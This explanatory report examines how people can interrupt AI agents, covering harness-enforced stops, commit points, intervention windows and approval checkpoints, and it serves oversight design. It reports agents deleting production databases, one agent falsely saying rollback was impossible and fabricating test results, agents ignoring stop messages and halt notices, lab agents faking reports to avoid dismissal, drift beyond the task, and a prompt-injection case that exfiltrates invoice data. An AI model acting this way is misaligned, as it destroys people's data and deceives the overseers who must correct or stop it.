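# Interrupting AI agents: when people can step in, and at what level of detail

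## What can be interrupted in an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that a program runs in a loop. The program carries out the actions the model requests until the work is done. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which returns text that a person can use or ignore, an agent reads files, edits records, sends messages and pays bills. People usually deploy agents so that they don't have to attend to every step, so they need to know when a person can still step in and exactly what stepping in stops.

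Interruption means any act by a person, or by a mechanism a person has authorised, that refuses, pauses, redirects, takes over or ends an agent's work. Lawmakers have mostly thought of it as a switch. The EU AI Act requires that people can interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The legal scholar Perez (2026) objects in *The Law of Stop* that such provisions rarely settle who may press the button, when, or what counts as a safe state afterwards. He surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Designers also have to choose what the button interrupts, because an agent can be interrupted at several points.

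### The loop

The program first sends the model a text containing the task, some standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model replies with more text. In OpenAI's *unrolling the codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent Codex, this reply is either a final answer to the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command to list the files in a directory. If it is a tool call, the program runs it, adds the result to the text it sent before, and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit. The sequence of steps in one task is the agent's trajectory.

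Engineers call the program around the model the harness. It controls what information the model receives and which tools it can call, and it holds the credentials (the passwords and keys that open accounts). *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how builders assemble agents, adds that harnesses in production also cap the number of steps, the cost and the running time, since the loop could run indefinitely without these limits. In a large deployment the harness is several programs. Perez includes the software that runs the loop, the connectors that link it to outside tools, and the services those connectors reach.

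The model cannot act on other systems directly. When a user asks it to send an email, it produces text requesting the email, and the email goes out only if the harness sends it.

### An agent that pays suppliers

In a hypothetical example, a company's agent pays its suppliers and makes 2,000 tool calls a day. Of these, 1,700 only read things such as invoices or messages, 250 edit records, and 50 release payments. Ten of the edits change a supplier's bank details.

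The agent reads an unverified email that gives new bank details for a supplier. It changes the supplier's record to match, then queues five payments of £4,800 to the new account, £24,000 in all.

Each step looks permitted by itself. The agent has to read email, it changes bank details ten times on a normal day, and paying suppliers is its job. The problem is the order of the steps and how little evidence the agent had for changing the bank details. The email could be genuine, but the money is about to move before anyone has found out. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) treats this as the characteristic risk of agents used in business: a series of individually permitted actions that together change a process in a way no one authorised.

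### A stop that binds and a stop that asks

Suppose a finance clerk notices the changed bank details while the agent is still queuing payments. She could type "stop" into the agent's conversation. The model would read her message on its next turn, along with the task, the instructions and the email, but its next output might still be another payment. Or she could use a control that makes the harness refuse payment calls, whatever the model produces. Perez bases his argument about halting on this difference. He argues that because the harness is conventional software, conventional measures work on it, such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection.

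*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) directly measures the gap between halts enforced by the harness and halts left to the model. The study gave six models a mock task with tools and placed a halt notice in one of the tool results. In one arm, the harness scanned every result and ended the loop when it found the notice. In the other, the harness left the model to comply. The harness stopped all 120 runs in its arm. The models stopped in 28 of 120 runs (23%), and the agents that carried on took a total of 195 further actions.

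Munirathinam acknowledges that the perfect score is guaranteed by the design, so the 23% is more informative. It is an average over six models whose results varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its runs, while none of the other five stopped in more than 5 of 20. In an earlier experiment in the same work, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ran a health check on a server. When the halt notice appeared in the output of a command, neither model ever mentioned it. When the same words arrived as a message in the conversation, the models acknowledged them in all 20 runs but finished the job every time.

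Most of these models are now old, and newer ones may well comply more often. The closest recent evidence is on a slightly different question, whether agents can judge for themselves when to stop. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents multi-stage analytical tasks, some of which included a point where a prerequisite had failed and the agent should have stopped. Wording the brief so that a justified stop counted as completing the task raised the rate at which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, stopped correctly from 23% to 79%, but lowered the rate at which it correctly continued from 82% to 67%. Even with that brief, 12 of the 13 agents stayed below 50% on correct stops. Instructions do change a model's behaviour, but the size of the effect varies between models, and they sometimes lead a model to skip work it should have done.

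An instruction written in advance is also a request, such as a line telling the payment agent not to pay a recently changed account. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) concludes from a real incident that a natural-language instruction is not necessarily an enforced boundary.

A stop in the harness affects only what passes through the harness. Munirathinam's interceptor, for example, cannot stop an agent that runs outside the loop it wraps. Asking the model to stop is still useful, because a model that complies can finish the minimal step that leaves things in order and report how far it got. It is reasonable to send that request first, as long as something else enforces the stop.

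### Five kinds of interruption

The mildest interruption is the refusal of a single tool call. The harness doesn't run the call, returns a result saying it was refused, and continues the loop. The agent may then try another way to achieve the same end. For this reason, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permissions, recommends that tools let people distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach.

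A pause stops the loop and keeps its state until a person or a condition releases it. Redirecting changes what the agent works on while it keeps going. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested this on web tasks by adding to the user's request, revising it, or retracting part of it partway through, without resetting the agent or discarding its progress. In a takeover, a person does the remaining work from the point the agent had reached. Takeover is most familiar from robotics, and Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, expect physical machines to need it because their actions unfold over time among people. Ending an agent stops the loop permanently.

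Tallam divides interruptions differently, into six types: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and rollback. Most of these are more specific forms of pausing and redirecting. Escalating means waiting for a higher authority's decision, and narrowing means letting the agent proceed with fewer permissions.

Unlike the other kinds of interruption, rollback acts on the world rather than on the agent. If the clerk ends the payment agent while five payments sit in the bank's queue, the bank will still send them on schedule. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore includes reversal in its definition of interruptibility, along with pausing, redirecting and stopping. The paper makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for halting an agent and, when necessary, reverting its effects.

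### Timing and granularity

Timing is the choice of whether to step in before, during or after an action. The most important moment is the commit point, after which the effect is impractical to undo. Tallam finds seven places in one turn of the loop where a control can sit: when the agent forms a plan, retrieves information, picks a tool, fills in the tool's arguments, commits the call and receives the output, and when the system seals the record of what happened. Blocking a call is easy until it leaves the system, but after that somebody has to compensate for its effects.

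In practice, people can sometimes reverse or stop an action after the agent's call. The edit to the supplier's bank details takes effect at once, but a second edit can easily restore the old details until somebody makes a payment using the new ones. A queued payment has left the harness, but the money is still in the company's account. The commit point comes when the bank sends the money, some time after the agent's last call, so a clerk who cancels the queue is intervening during the action. If the agent asks her only after the money has been sent, she has nothing left to decide. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls a question asked after an irreversible act "notification rather than control".

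Granularity is the unit an interruption applies to. It is a separate choice from timing, so a person can judge a whole plan in advance or a single call afterward. These are the options in the supplier case.

| Unit | What the clerk stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| One tool call | One payment of £4,800 | The other four payments |
| A class of actions | Every payment to an account that changed that day | All other payments, reads and edits |
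| A plan | The sequence "change the details, then pay" | Other ways of paying the same supplier |
| A task | All work on paying this supplier | Work for every other supplier |
| The agent | All of its 2,000 daily calls | Any other agent that pays from the altered record |
| A group of agents | Every agent that pays from supplier records | Payments already in the bank's queue |

Overseeing an agent in small units takes a lot of attention, while interrupting it in large units stops a lot of legitimate work. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a structural limit. Continuous intervention on single actions removes the autonomy people deploy agents for, and intervention on aggregated patterns is too coarse when the pattern becomes clear only after the harm. Each level also hides information from the person working at it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*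 notes that someone approving a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level argument. For example, "Update the supplier's record and settle its open invoices" is a good plan, but it doesn't show that the agent will use the wrong account number.

### Three families of control

An approval checkpoint makes the agent wait before acting until a person accepts or rejects what it proposes, which is usually a tool call and sometimes a plan. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists four things a checkpoint needs to work: a boundary on the agent's authority, placement according to risk, an independent basis for the person's judgement, and the power to actually stop the action. The independent basis is easy to leave out. For example, a clerk who sees only a familiar supplier's name and the sum of £4,800 has no reason to reject the payment. Somebody also has to be there to answer. *Harness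 Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that when Anthropic's Claude Code runs a subordinate agent in the background, it automatically denies any request that would otherwise have gone to a person for approval.

A policy layer is a set of rules outside the model that allow, refuse or escalate an action based on its observable properties, such as the tool, the recipient, the amount or what happened earlier in the session. No person needs to be present when a rule is applied. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code checks each call against rules that deny, then rules that ask the user, then rules that allow. The first match decides, so a broad denial overrides a narrower permission. The layer's effectiveness depends on how well whoever wrote the rules anticipated what could go wrong. For the payment agent, a rule that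 holds any payment to an account changed within the past week would catch all five payments, while a limit of £5,000 per payment would catch none of them.

Semantic-level controls are harder to define because the term has no standard meaning, and the related word "intent" is used in several ways. Zhou and colleagues use "intent capture" for the step where a harness turns a model's free text into an explicit command it can validate, which concerns the form of a call. Tallam's architecture has a layer that "adjudicates intent", by which he means weighing a proposed action against the agent's plan, the session history and the chain of people and agents who delegated the authority. A careful rule-writer could write much of that as policy. *Let the Agent Do It?* comes closer to the everyday meaning of intent by distinguishing what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended.

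In this report, a semantic-level control is one that judges or changes what the agent is trying to do, not only the form of its next call. Either the trigger for an interruption or the change it makes can be semantic, and one is enough. A monitor has a semantic trigger if it compares the agent's actions that morning with the task the company set and flags that nobody asked the agent to change a supplier's bank details because of an email, even if it then blocks only one payment. A clerk who happens to notice the change can make a semantic correction without such a monitor, by telling the agent to treat new bank details as unconfirmed until someone has phoned the supplier, while it continues with everyone else's invoices.

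These categories overlap. The rule about recently changed accounts stops the same five payments as the monitor would, though it checks only a date and an account number, not purposes. The clerk's new instruction, however well she words it, reaches the model as text, so the model could still make the five payments unless the harness also holds them.

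## How interruptions come too late

A hold on payments saves the company's money only if it begins before the bank sends that money. The time available is the intervention window, which runs from the first observable sign of trouble to the commit point. Three things use it up. Somebody or something has to detect the trouble, somebody has to decide what to do about it, and the stop has to take effect. The test is a sum:

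*time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect < intervention window*

Suppose the supplier case runs as follows one morning.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent changes the supplier's bank details |
| 10:05 | A monitor sends the clerk an alert |
| 10:15 | The bank releases the five payments |
| 10:25 | The clerk opens the alert |
| 10:26 | Her stop takes effect |

The window lasted 15 minutes, from 10:00 to 10:15. The interruption took 26 minutes: five for detection, 20 while the alert sat unopened, and one for the clerk to decide and stop the payments. She stopped them 11 minutes after the window closed, by which time £24,000 had gone.

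Splitting up the delay helps in choosing a fix. A monitor that raised the alert instantly would have saved five minutes and left the stop six minutes late. A faster stop button could have saved one minute at most. To stop the payments in time, the clerk needed to open the alert less than nine minutes after it arrived. The harness could instead hold the payments automatically when the alert goes out, which would stop them at about 10:06 and let her decide later. The company could also ask its bank to wait an hour before releasing payments, which would move the commit point to 11:15.

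Average response times are a poor guide here. If a clerk opens nine alerts in ten after three minutes, and the tenth after an hour because she is at lunch, her average is 8.7 minutes. This is just inside the limit, but she opens one alert in ten far too late.

A late stop can still be worth making, because each payment has its own commit point. If the bank had released the payments one at a time, every five minutes from 10:15, the clerk's stop at 10:26 would have prevented the last two, worth £9,600.

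Some organisations limit the time to decide. According to an opinion article in Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts is to pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible default because the activity stops if nobody responds. But in the supplier case, the 30 minutes would have ended at 10:35, and the money left at 10:15. The deadline for each type of action has to depend on how long people have to stop it, since a single deadline would be too late for some actions.

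### Finding the commit point

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* roughly sorts actions by whether they can be reversed. It lists financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending messages as irreversible. It counts work in a test environment as reversible, along with some actions through outside services, depending on the service. This is a good way to decide where to look first, but it can't show when an action reaches its commit point, because that depends on the systems that carry out the action.

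One example comes from PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026 (the date in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*), the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task when it deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depend on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider, removed the database and its backups in nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage. According to Tom's Hardware, Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data.

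According to Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, the database was deleted immediately because the agent used Railway's API, the interface that other programs use. The API ran deletions at once, with no option to undo them, while customers who deleted a database from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes, so there are now two days to cancel a deletion requested through the API.

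The backups had also survived. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, which carries ABC News's report, quotes Abdelwahab explaining that Railway keeps disaster backups offsite and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Crane could no longer undo the deletion himself, and he could see nothing on his screen to indicate that Railway still could.

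Designers can find commit points by testing. For each type of action, they can use the same route and credentials as the agent to act on a dummy record, then try to undo the action after a minute, an hour and a day. The longest delay at which the undo still works, at a cost the company would accept, is a safe estimate of the commit point. Designers also need to know who can undo the action and whether that person works at weekends. The results for the payment agent might look like this.

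| Action | Commit point | What remains possible afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | None, while the contents stay inside the company | |
| Change bank details | When the bank sends a payment that uses them | Restore the old details and try to recover the money |
| Queue a payment | When the bank sends it | Ask the receiving bank to return it |
| Email a supplier | When the message leaves the company's mail server | Send a correction |
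| Delete a record | When the retention period ends, or at once if there isn't one | Restore a separate backup, if one exists |

Reviewing actions one at a time misses some of the danger, because one action can remove the means of undoing another. An agent can delete either a database or its backup without permanent loss while the other exists, but deleting both can make the data unrecoverable.

The supplier case is similar. If the agent pays a genuine supplier twice, the supplier will normally return the money or credit it against the next invoice, which is why the company treats small payment errors as reversible. Once the agent has changed the account number, the same error sends money to a stranger who has no reason to give it back. Either step can be undone until 10:15, when the two together cause a loss. So the designer has to work out the commit point again whenever an earlier step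 has changed what a later one would do.

### The action finishes before anyone can react

Even with the best alert, no person can detect, judge and stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. Perez describes the same problem in one of his six scenarios of how stops fail, which are based on documented incidents and research. In that scenario, called "the liquidated portfolio", an agent sells an investor's holdings faster than the investor can read the confirmations. Reversing completed trades is slow and expensive, and it never recovers everything.

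The payment agent is much slower than that, but still fast by human standards. If it makes its 2,000 calls evenly over an eight-hour day, it makes one about every 14 seconds. While the alert waited 20 minutes in the clerk's inbox, the agent would have made more than 80 further calls.

When an action finishes before a person can step in, it has to be checked before it starts, or the point at which it becomes irreversible has to move later. Railway's 48-hour delay is a small inconvenience for its customers, because hardly anyone needs a database deleted immediately. But an investor selling shares in a falling market can't wait two days. Trades have to be checked before the order goes out, and the check will usually have to be automatic, since having a person read each order would delay the trade again.

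### The stop reaches the model but not the harness

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had an assistant called OpenClaw connected to her email. In February 2026 she asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. Her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens the earlier conversation to fit within what the model can read. Compaction dropped her instruction to wait, and the agent began clearing out old email. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced her account and screenshots on his blog.

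Timestamped screenshots show that Yue asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm, told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it. By her account in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent stopped only when she killed every process on the machine.

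Yue detected the problem and decided what to do within a minute or two. Nearly all the delay came from getting the stop to take effect, because her messages went to the model while the harness kept running the model's commands. The control that could force a stop was on a machine in another location.

However, PC Gamer reported a reply on X claiming that the word "stop" makes OpenClaw abort whatever it is doing. If so, she could have stopped it from her phone, but her longer messages didn't trigger the command. That would still be a bad design, since someone watching an agent delete their email is unlikely to remember the exact wording. A stop button outside the conversation, on the device the person is carrying, would be within reach and wouldn't require them to remember a command.

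The case rests on Yue's own account, as does the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). She said the same set-up had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. That inbox never made the conversation long enough to trigger compaction, so the test could not have exposed the fault. The ability to stop an agent therefore needs to be tested on a job as large as the real one.

### Instructions already sent continue elsewhere

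Suppose the clerk is quicker and shuts the agent down at 10:12, three minutes before the deadline. The five payments are already in the bank's queue and will still go out at 10:15 unless the bank cancels them. Her stop counts as effective only once the bank confirms the cancellation, so the time to take effect runs until that confirmation.

The Gulf News article gives its own payment example, in which a business that has stopped the agent still has to find out whether each payment is pending, has completed or can be stopped. The article warns about the "quiet dashboard", which shows no activity from the agent while connected services continue to carry out its earlier instructions. It also cites guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models.

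Even cutting every link doesn't undo damage already done. In Perez's desalination plant scenario, a misaligned agent that allocates energy diverts power to its own computing and takes down the plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, whose capacity returns over several days, and until then people have no other supply. In a case like this, people need to interrupt the agent before the plants go down. After that, the country needs a reserve of water more than a way to stop the agent.

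For the payment agent, the clerk therefore needs a list of every place where an instruction can wait: the bank's queue, the outgoing mail, scheduled jobs, and any other agent that has picked up the altered record. If she has to draw up that list during the incident, she has less time left to step in.

### Work is left half done

Someone might stop the payment agent for maintenance when there is no fraud. The bank has just sent five payments to a supplier, but the agent has marked only three of the invoices as paid. When the agent restarts, it pays the other two again because they still look open, and the company overpays by £9,600.

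That stop prevented further payments, but it came between two steps that belong together. Perez compares the problem to a chemical plant, where operators follow a set order because an abrupt halt can cause the release they are trying to prevent. What an interrupted agent leaves behind is less dangerous, but staff still have to sort it out. The Gulf News article recommends that they check unfinished transactions, correct records and find out whether scheduled work is still active before they restart anything.

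The designer has to know where the work can safely stop, as well as the last moment for stopping it. Sometimes these conflict. If the agent is about to send money to an account nobody has confirmed, it is better to stop it immediately, even at an awkward point, and clean up afterwards. An agent that is only working too slowly can finish recording the payments it has made before it stops.

### Drift never produces one alarming step

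Unlike the worked timeline, which begins when the agent changes the bank details at 10:00, Perez's scenario of the drifting assistant has no clear starting point. A company deploys an ordinary assistant widely with weak supervision, and the assistant moves beyond its assigned task in steps that each look reasonable. Nobody stops it, because no single step would justify doing so.

Over a month, the payment agent could drift toward accepting weaker evidence for a change of bank details. At first it accepts only a signed letter. Then it accepts a scanned letter emailed from a known address. Later a plain email from that address is enough, and finally any email that quotes a real invoice number. Each decision resembles the one before it. The agent still changes about ten accounts a day, so a monitor that counts changes would not detect the drift.

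The timing test fails here because nobody can say when the window opened. In hindsight, it probably opened when the agent accepted the first scanned letter, but nobody would have raised an alert about that. Detecting this kind of change requires comparing what the agent does now with what the company originally allowed. Partnership on AI recommends layering checks before actions, during them and across steps, and only the checks across steps could catch it. But the same report warns that monitoring can be as expensive as running the agents, and that badly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm the people who receive the alerts.

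Discussions of agents that resist being switched off usually pay too little attention to drift. Perez cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which resisting shutdown was one of the least common kinds of misalignment, at roughly 16%. The rates were far higher in tests that researchers built to put models under pressure. He concludes that quiet drift is the common failure in realistic settings. He also points out that it is detectable, since a simple monitor in one study flagged most violations three or four steps before they happened.

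### The reviewer sees only the final output

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, whose tools build software from plain-language requests. During a freeze on changes, the agent deleted a live database that held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since the agent could still delete the data. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes the deletion to an overly broad configuration that let the agent write to production systems during a development task.

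Lemkin discovered the loss on the ninth day of his experiment, according to Tom's Hardware. He asked the agent whether he could roll the database back to an earlier version, and it said this was impossible. In a post dated 18 July, which LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that the rollback had worked. Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was automatically separating development databases from production ones. He also promised better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

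Lemkin was relying on the agent to tell him what it had done and what he could still do about it. If he had believed its false answer, he would have given up on data he could recover. The Stack found that Replit's own documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. A person deciding whether it is too late to intervene should treat the agent's answer as a guess and check the system that holds the data.

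The agent also fabricated test results and data, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, named after Lemkin's company. Someone who reviewed only its reports could have thought the work was going well. Perez describes laboratory versions of this problem, including one case study in which financial agents facing dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and denied it when confronted. He cautions that such experiments use artificial dilemmas and show only that the behaviour is possible.

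In his dual-use catastrophe scenario, an extreme case of this idea, a system with its own objective gets around a safeguard on a powerful model and uses the model to cause catastrophic harm. The proof that would justify stopping the system may become scarcer as the stakes rise, and the system may also resist being stopped. No real incident closely resembles this scenario, but it depends on the same weakness as Lemkin's case, which is that the evidence for stopping a system comes from that system.

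A reviewer can miss the problem even when the agent reports honestly. The payment agent might truthfully tell the clerk in an end-of-day summary that it settled five invoices for £24,000, but the change of bank details would appear only in the record of its steps. The summary also arrives hours after 10:15, so reading it more carefully would help the investigation but wouldn't save any of the money.

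### A stop is available and nobody uses it

When an approach is unstable, for instance because the aircraft is coming in too fast, pilots have to abandon the landing, climb away and try again. This is called a go-around. Perez cites the Flight Safety Foundation's finding that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in one, even though pilots are trained, have the controls in their hands and have a rule for when to go around. Most of the other unstable approaches presumably end in a safe landing, which makes it easier to carry on the next time. A clerk who has seen a hundred false alerts probably won't intervene more reliably than pilots do. The aviation industry has responded with automatic warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

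Perez also gives an example from everyday life. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two incidents can't prove that the campaign made the difference, but the equipment was the same both times.

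People may also hold back because they are unsure whether they are allowed to stop the agent, or expect trouble if they are wrong. Others, after too many requests, approve whatever appears on the screen (approval fatigue). The NCSC advises deciding before deployment who monitors an agent and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. If the clerk at 10:25 has to ask her manager first, that conversation is part of the time to decide.

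Sometimes the person who sees the problem has no way to stop the agent. In Perez's kitchen fire scenario, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the room is a child with no account. An ordinary switch on the oven would be enough, but the system doesn't have one.

The same division appeared between two companies in July 2026, when agents from an OpenAI test of models' ability to attack computer systems broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The dates come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and its later technical timeline, from OpenAI (2026), and from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal.

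| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 UTC | Earliest attacker action that Hugging Face later recovered | Hugging Face |
| 11 July | The agents attack Hugging Face's production systems | Tom's Hardware |
| 13 July, 14:14 UTC | Last attacker action that Hugging Face recovered | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly attributes it to models it was testing | OpenAI |

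The date of detection is less certain. The Journal reported that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which points to 11 July. In its disclosure on Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face said it had detected the attack "earlier this week", which suggests 12 or 13 July. Either way, the agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems.

Hugging Face shut the agents out of its own infrastructure, but it couldn't terminate them. OpenAI could, but its public attribution came eight days after the last recovered action. OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, but not when. The Journal reported that the models appeared to have been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them.

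When an agent can reach other organisations, the time to decide includes the time a victim needs to find out whose agent it is. Once the victim knows, it can call the operator. Until then, it can only defend its own systems, and the agent can still move on to other organisations.

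## Placing approval checkpoints

With an approval checkpoint, the agent can't send money until the clerk answers, so she doesn't have to stop a payment before the bank processes it. But each request takes some of her attention, and if the agent asks about everything, she will probably have stopped checking carefully by the time it asks about the fraudulent payments.

Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 production agent systems in April 2026 and found that 15 asked people to approve actions while the agent was running. They compared the approval mechanisms along six dimensions.

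| Dimension | What the designer decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What the person approves | A command, a batch of actions, a plan, a change to a file |
| Granularity | How much one answer covers | One command, one plan, one session |
| Trigger | When the agent has to ask | Every action, dangerous commands, high estimated risk |
| Information | What the person sees | A bare question, the raw command, an explanation of the risk |
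| Response options | How the person can answer | Allow, deny, always allow, edit |
| Fatigue mitigation | How the system reduces the number of requests | Standing approvals, approval of whole plans |

An organisation also has to decide who answers the requests and what the harness does when nobody answers.

### What needs approval

No one would ask a clerk to approve the payment agent's 1,700 daily reads, so she would review only the 300 calls that change something. We assume each review takes her two minutes.

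| What she reviews | Reviews a day | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All edits and payments | 300 | 10 hours |
| Payments and changes of bank details | 60 | 2 hours |
| Changes of bank details only | 10 | 20 minutes |

In an eight-hour day she can do 240 reviews. If the agent needed approval for every edit and payment, 60 requests would still be waiting at the end of the day. To keep up, she would have to cut each review to 96 seconds and do nothing else all day.

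So the designer has to choose which steps need approval. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer as a person would, recommends asking for confirmation when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope. For low-risk navigation, a log and a check afterwards may be enough. The paper also recommends steering agents towards drafts and other reversible steps. The payment agent could prepare any number of payments as drafts and ask for approval only before releasing them.

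Changes to bank details also need approval, even though a second edit can undo them. Reviewing all ten changes takes 20 minutes a day, and this is the easiest place to stop this fraud.

Many deployed agents run for only a few steps before a person intervenes. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025. Of the 60 respondents who reported how far their production or pilot system runs alone, 68% said a person intervenes after ten steps or fewer (the abstract has "at most 10", the main text "fewer than 10"), and 47% said after fewer than five. The interviewed teams limited their agents deliberately because they couldn't otherwise make them reliable enough, and 16 of the 20 set the sequence of steps in advance.

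Pan and colleagues recruited participants through industry events and their own networks, and they warn against reading the percentages as fixed rates for the whole industry. The figures are also a year old. Even when the step count is low, the person may not have looked at the step that mattered. If the payment agent stopped after every ten calls, the clerk would have 200 reviews a day, which would take six hours and 40 minutes. Since 85% of the agent's calls are reads, most of those stops would come straight after a read.

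### One call, a plan, a stage or a session

When the clerk approves a single call, she sees the exact account number and amount. But she has to judge the call without seeing the earlier steps, unless the request includes them, and make many such judgments a day.

Approving a plan takes one decision. Devin, a coding agent that Wang and colleagues surveyed, asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. But the payment agent would make its plan before receiving the information that ought to change it. At 9:00 the agent might propose to read the morning's messages, update supplier records and pay the invoices that are due. The clerk would be right to approve this. The fraudulent email could arrive at 9:50, and the agent could act on it without departing from the plan.

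The user study closest to a direct comparison is *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), in which 248 people worked with agents on six simulated everyday tasks of varying risk, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agents wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, and the researchers analysed how people's involvement at each stage affected the results and their trust in the agents. The agents could do well when the plan was good and people took part in the execution where necessary. However, plans that merely looked plausible easily led people to misjudge how far to trust the agent. This is a reason to keep some checks during execution, even when the plan looks good.

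Asking people to confirm each stage is a compromise between having them approve every action and having them approve only the final result. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirmation at intermediate points with a single confirmation at the end, in an experiment with 48 participants. Intermediate confirmation cut task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. This is probably because correcting a mistake early leaves less work to redo. The results on speed and preference don't establish that people caught more errors.

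To use stages, the payment agent could collect its 50 payments into two runs a day. The clerk would review each run as a list, with recently changed accounts at the top. She would then see five payments to the same new account together, whereas separate requests might reach her an hour apart. She should still approve each change of bank details individually, because she can verify each one by phoning the supplier.

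The widest option is approval for a whole session, which lets the agent work until it finishes without asking again. This has the same problems as other standing approvals.

### What the reviewer sees

Suppose the checkpoint works and the agent asks the clerk before it changes the supplier's bank details. If the request reads "Update supplier record?", she can't tell this edit from the rest of the 250 the agent makes each day. If it gives the old and new account numbers, she knows that the details are changing but not why. She can see that the change rests on one unverified message only if the request includes the email. She can then phone the supplier, using the number the company already has rather than one from the email.

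She needs to see the email itself, because an agent that has accepted it as genuine might summarise it as "supplier has notified us of new bank details", which is true and would reassure her.

Approval requests in current products often show much less than this. Wang and colleagues found that the most informative displays, such as a before-and-after comparison of a file or an outline of a plan, come with the less common kinds of approval. Most requests are for single commands, and for these the person usually sees one line of raw text. ChatGPT's Actions and the agent Manus showed little more than a question about whether to allow the action.

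In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much the display matters. In one example, similar to the supplier case, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note contains hidden instructions that cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

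Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about requests like this, half of them harmful. Each person used one of four interfaces.

| What the interface showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
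| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last interface showed the user's restriction word for word and then stated in one place what the action would do, for example that the attachment contained raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Each statement linked to the events behind it.

Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. Organising them may also have reduced harmful approvals, by 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but only 20 people used each interface, and the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Where the harm depended on a chain of several steps, the two richest interfaces did equally badly, with 7 harmful approvals out of 30 each.

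At the median of 33 seconds per review, rather than the assumed two minutes, 60 reviews would take about 33 minutes and 300 would take under three hours. But the volunteers had all their evidence on one screen and did not have to phone anyone. Two minutes is probably more than most payments need, but not enough for a change of bank details.

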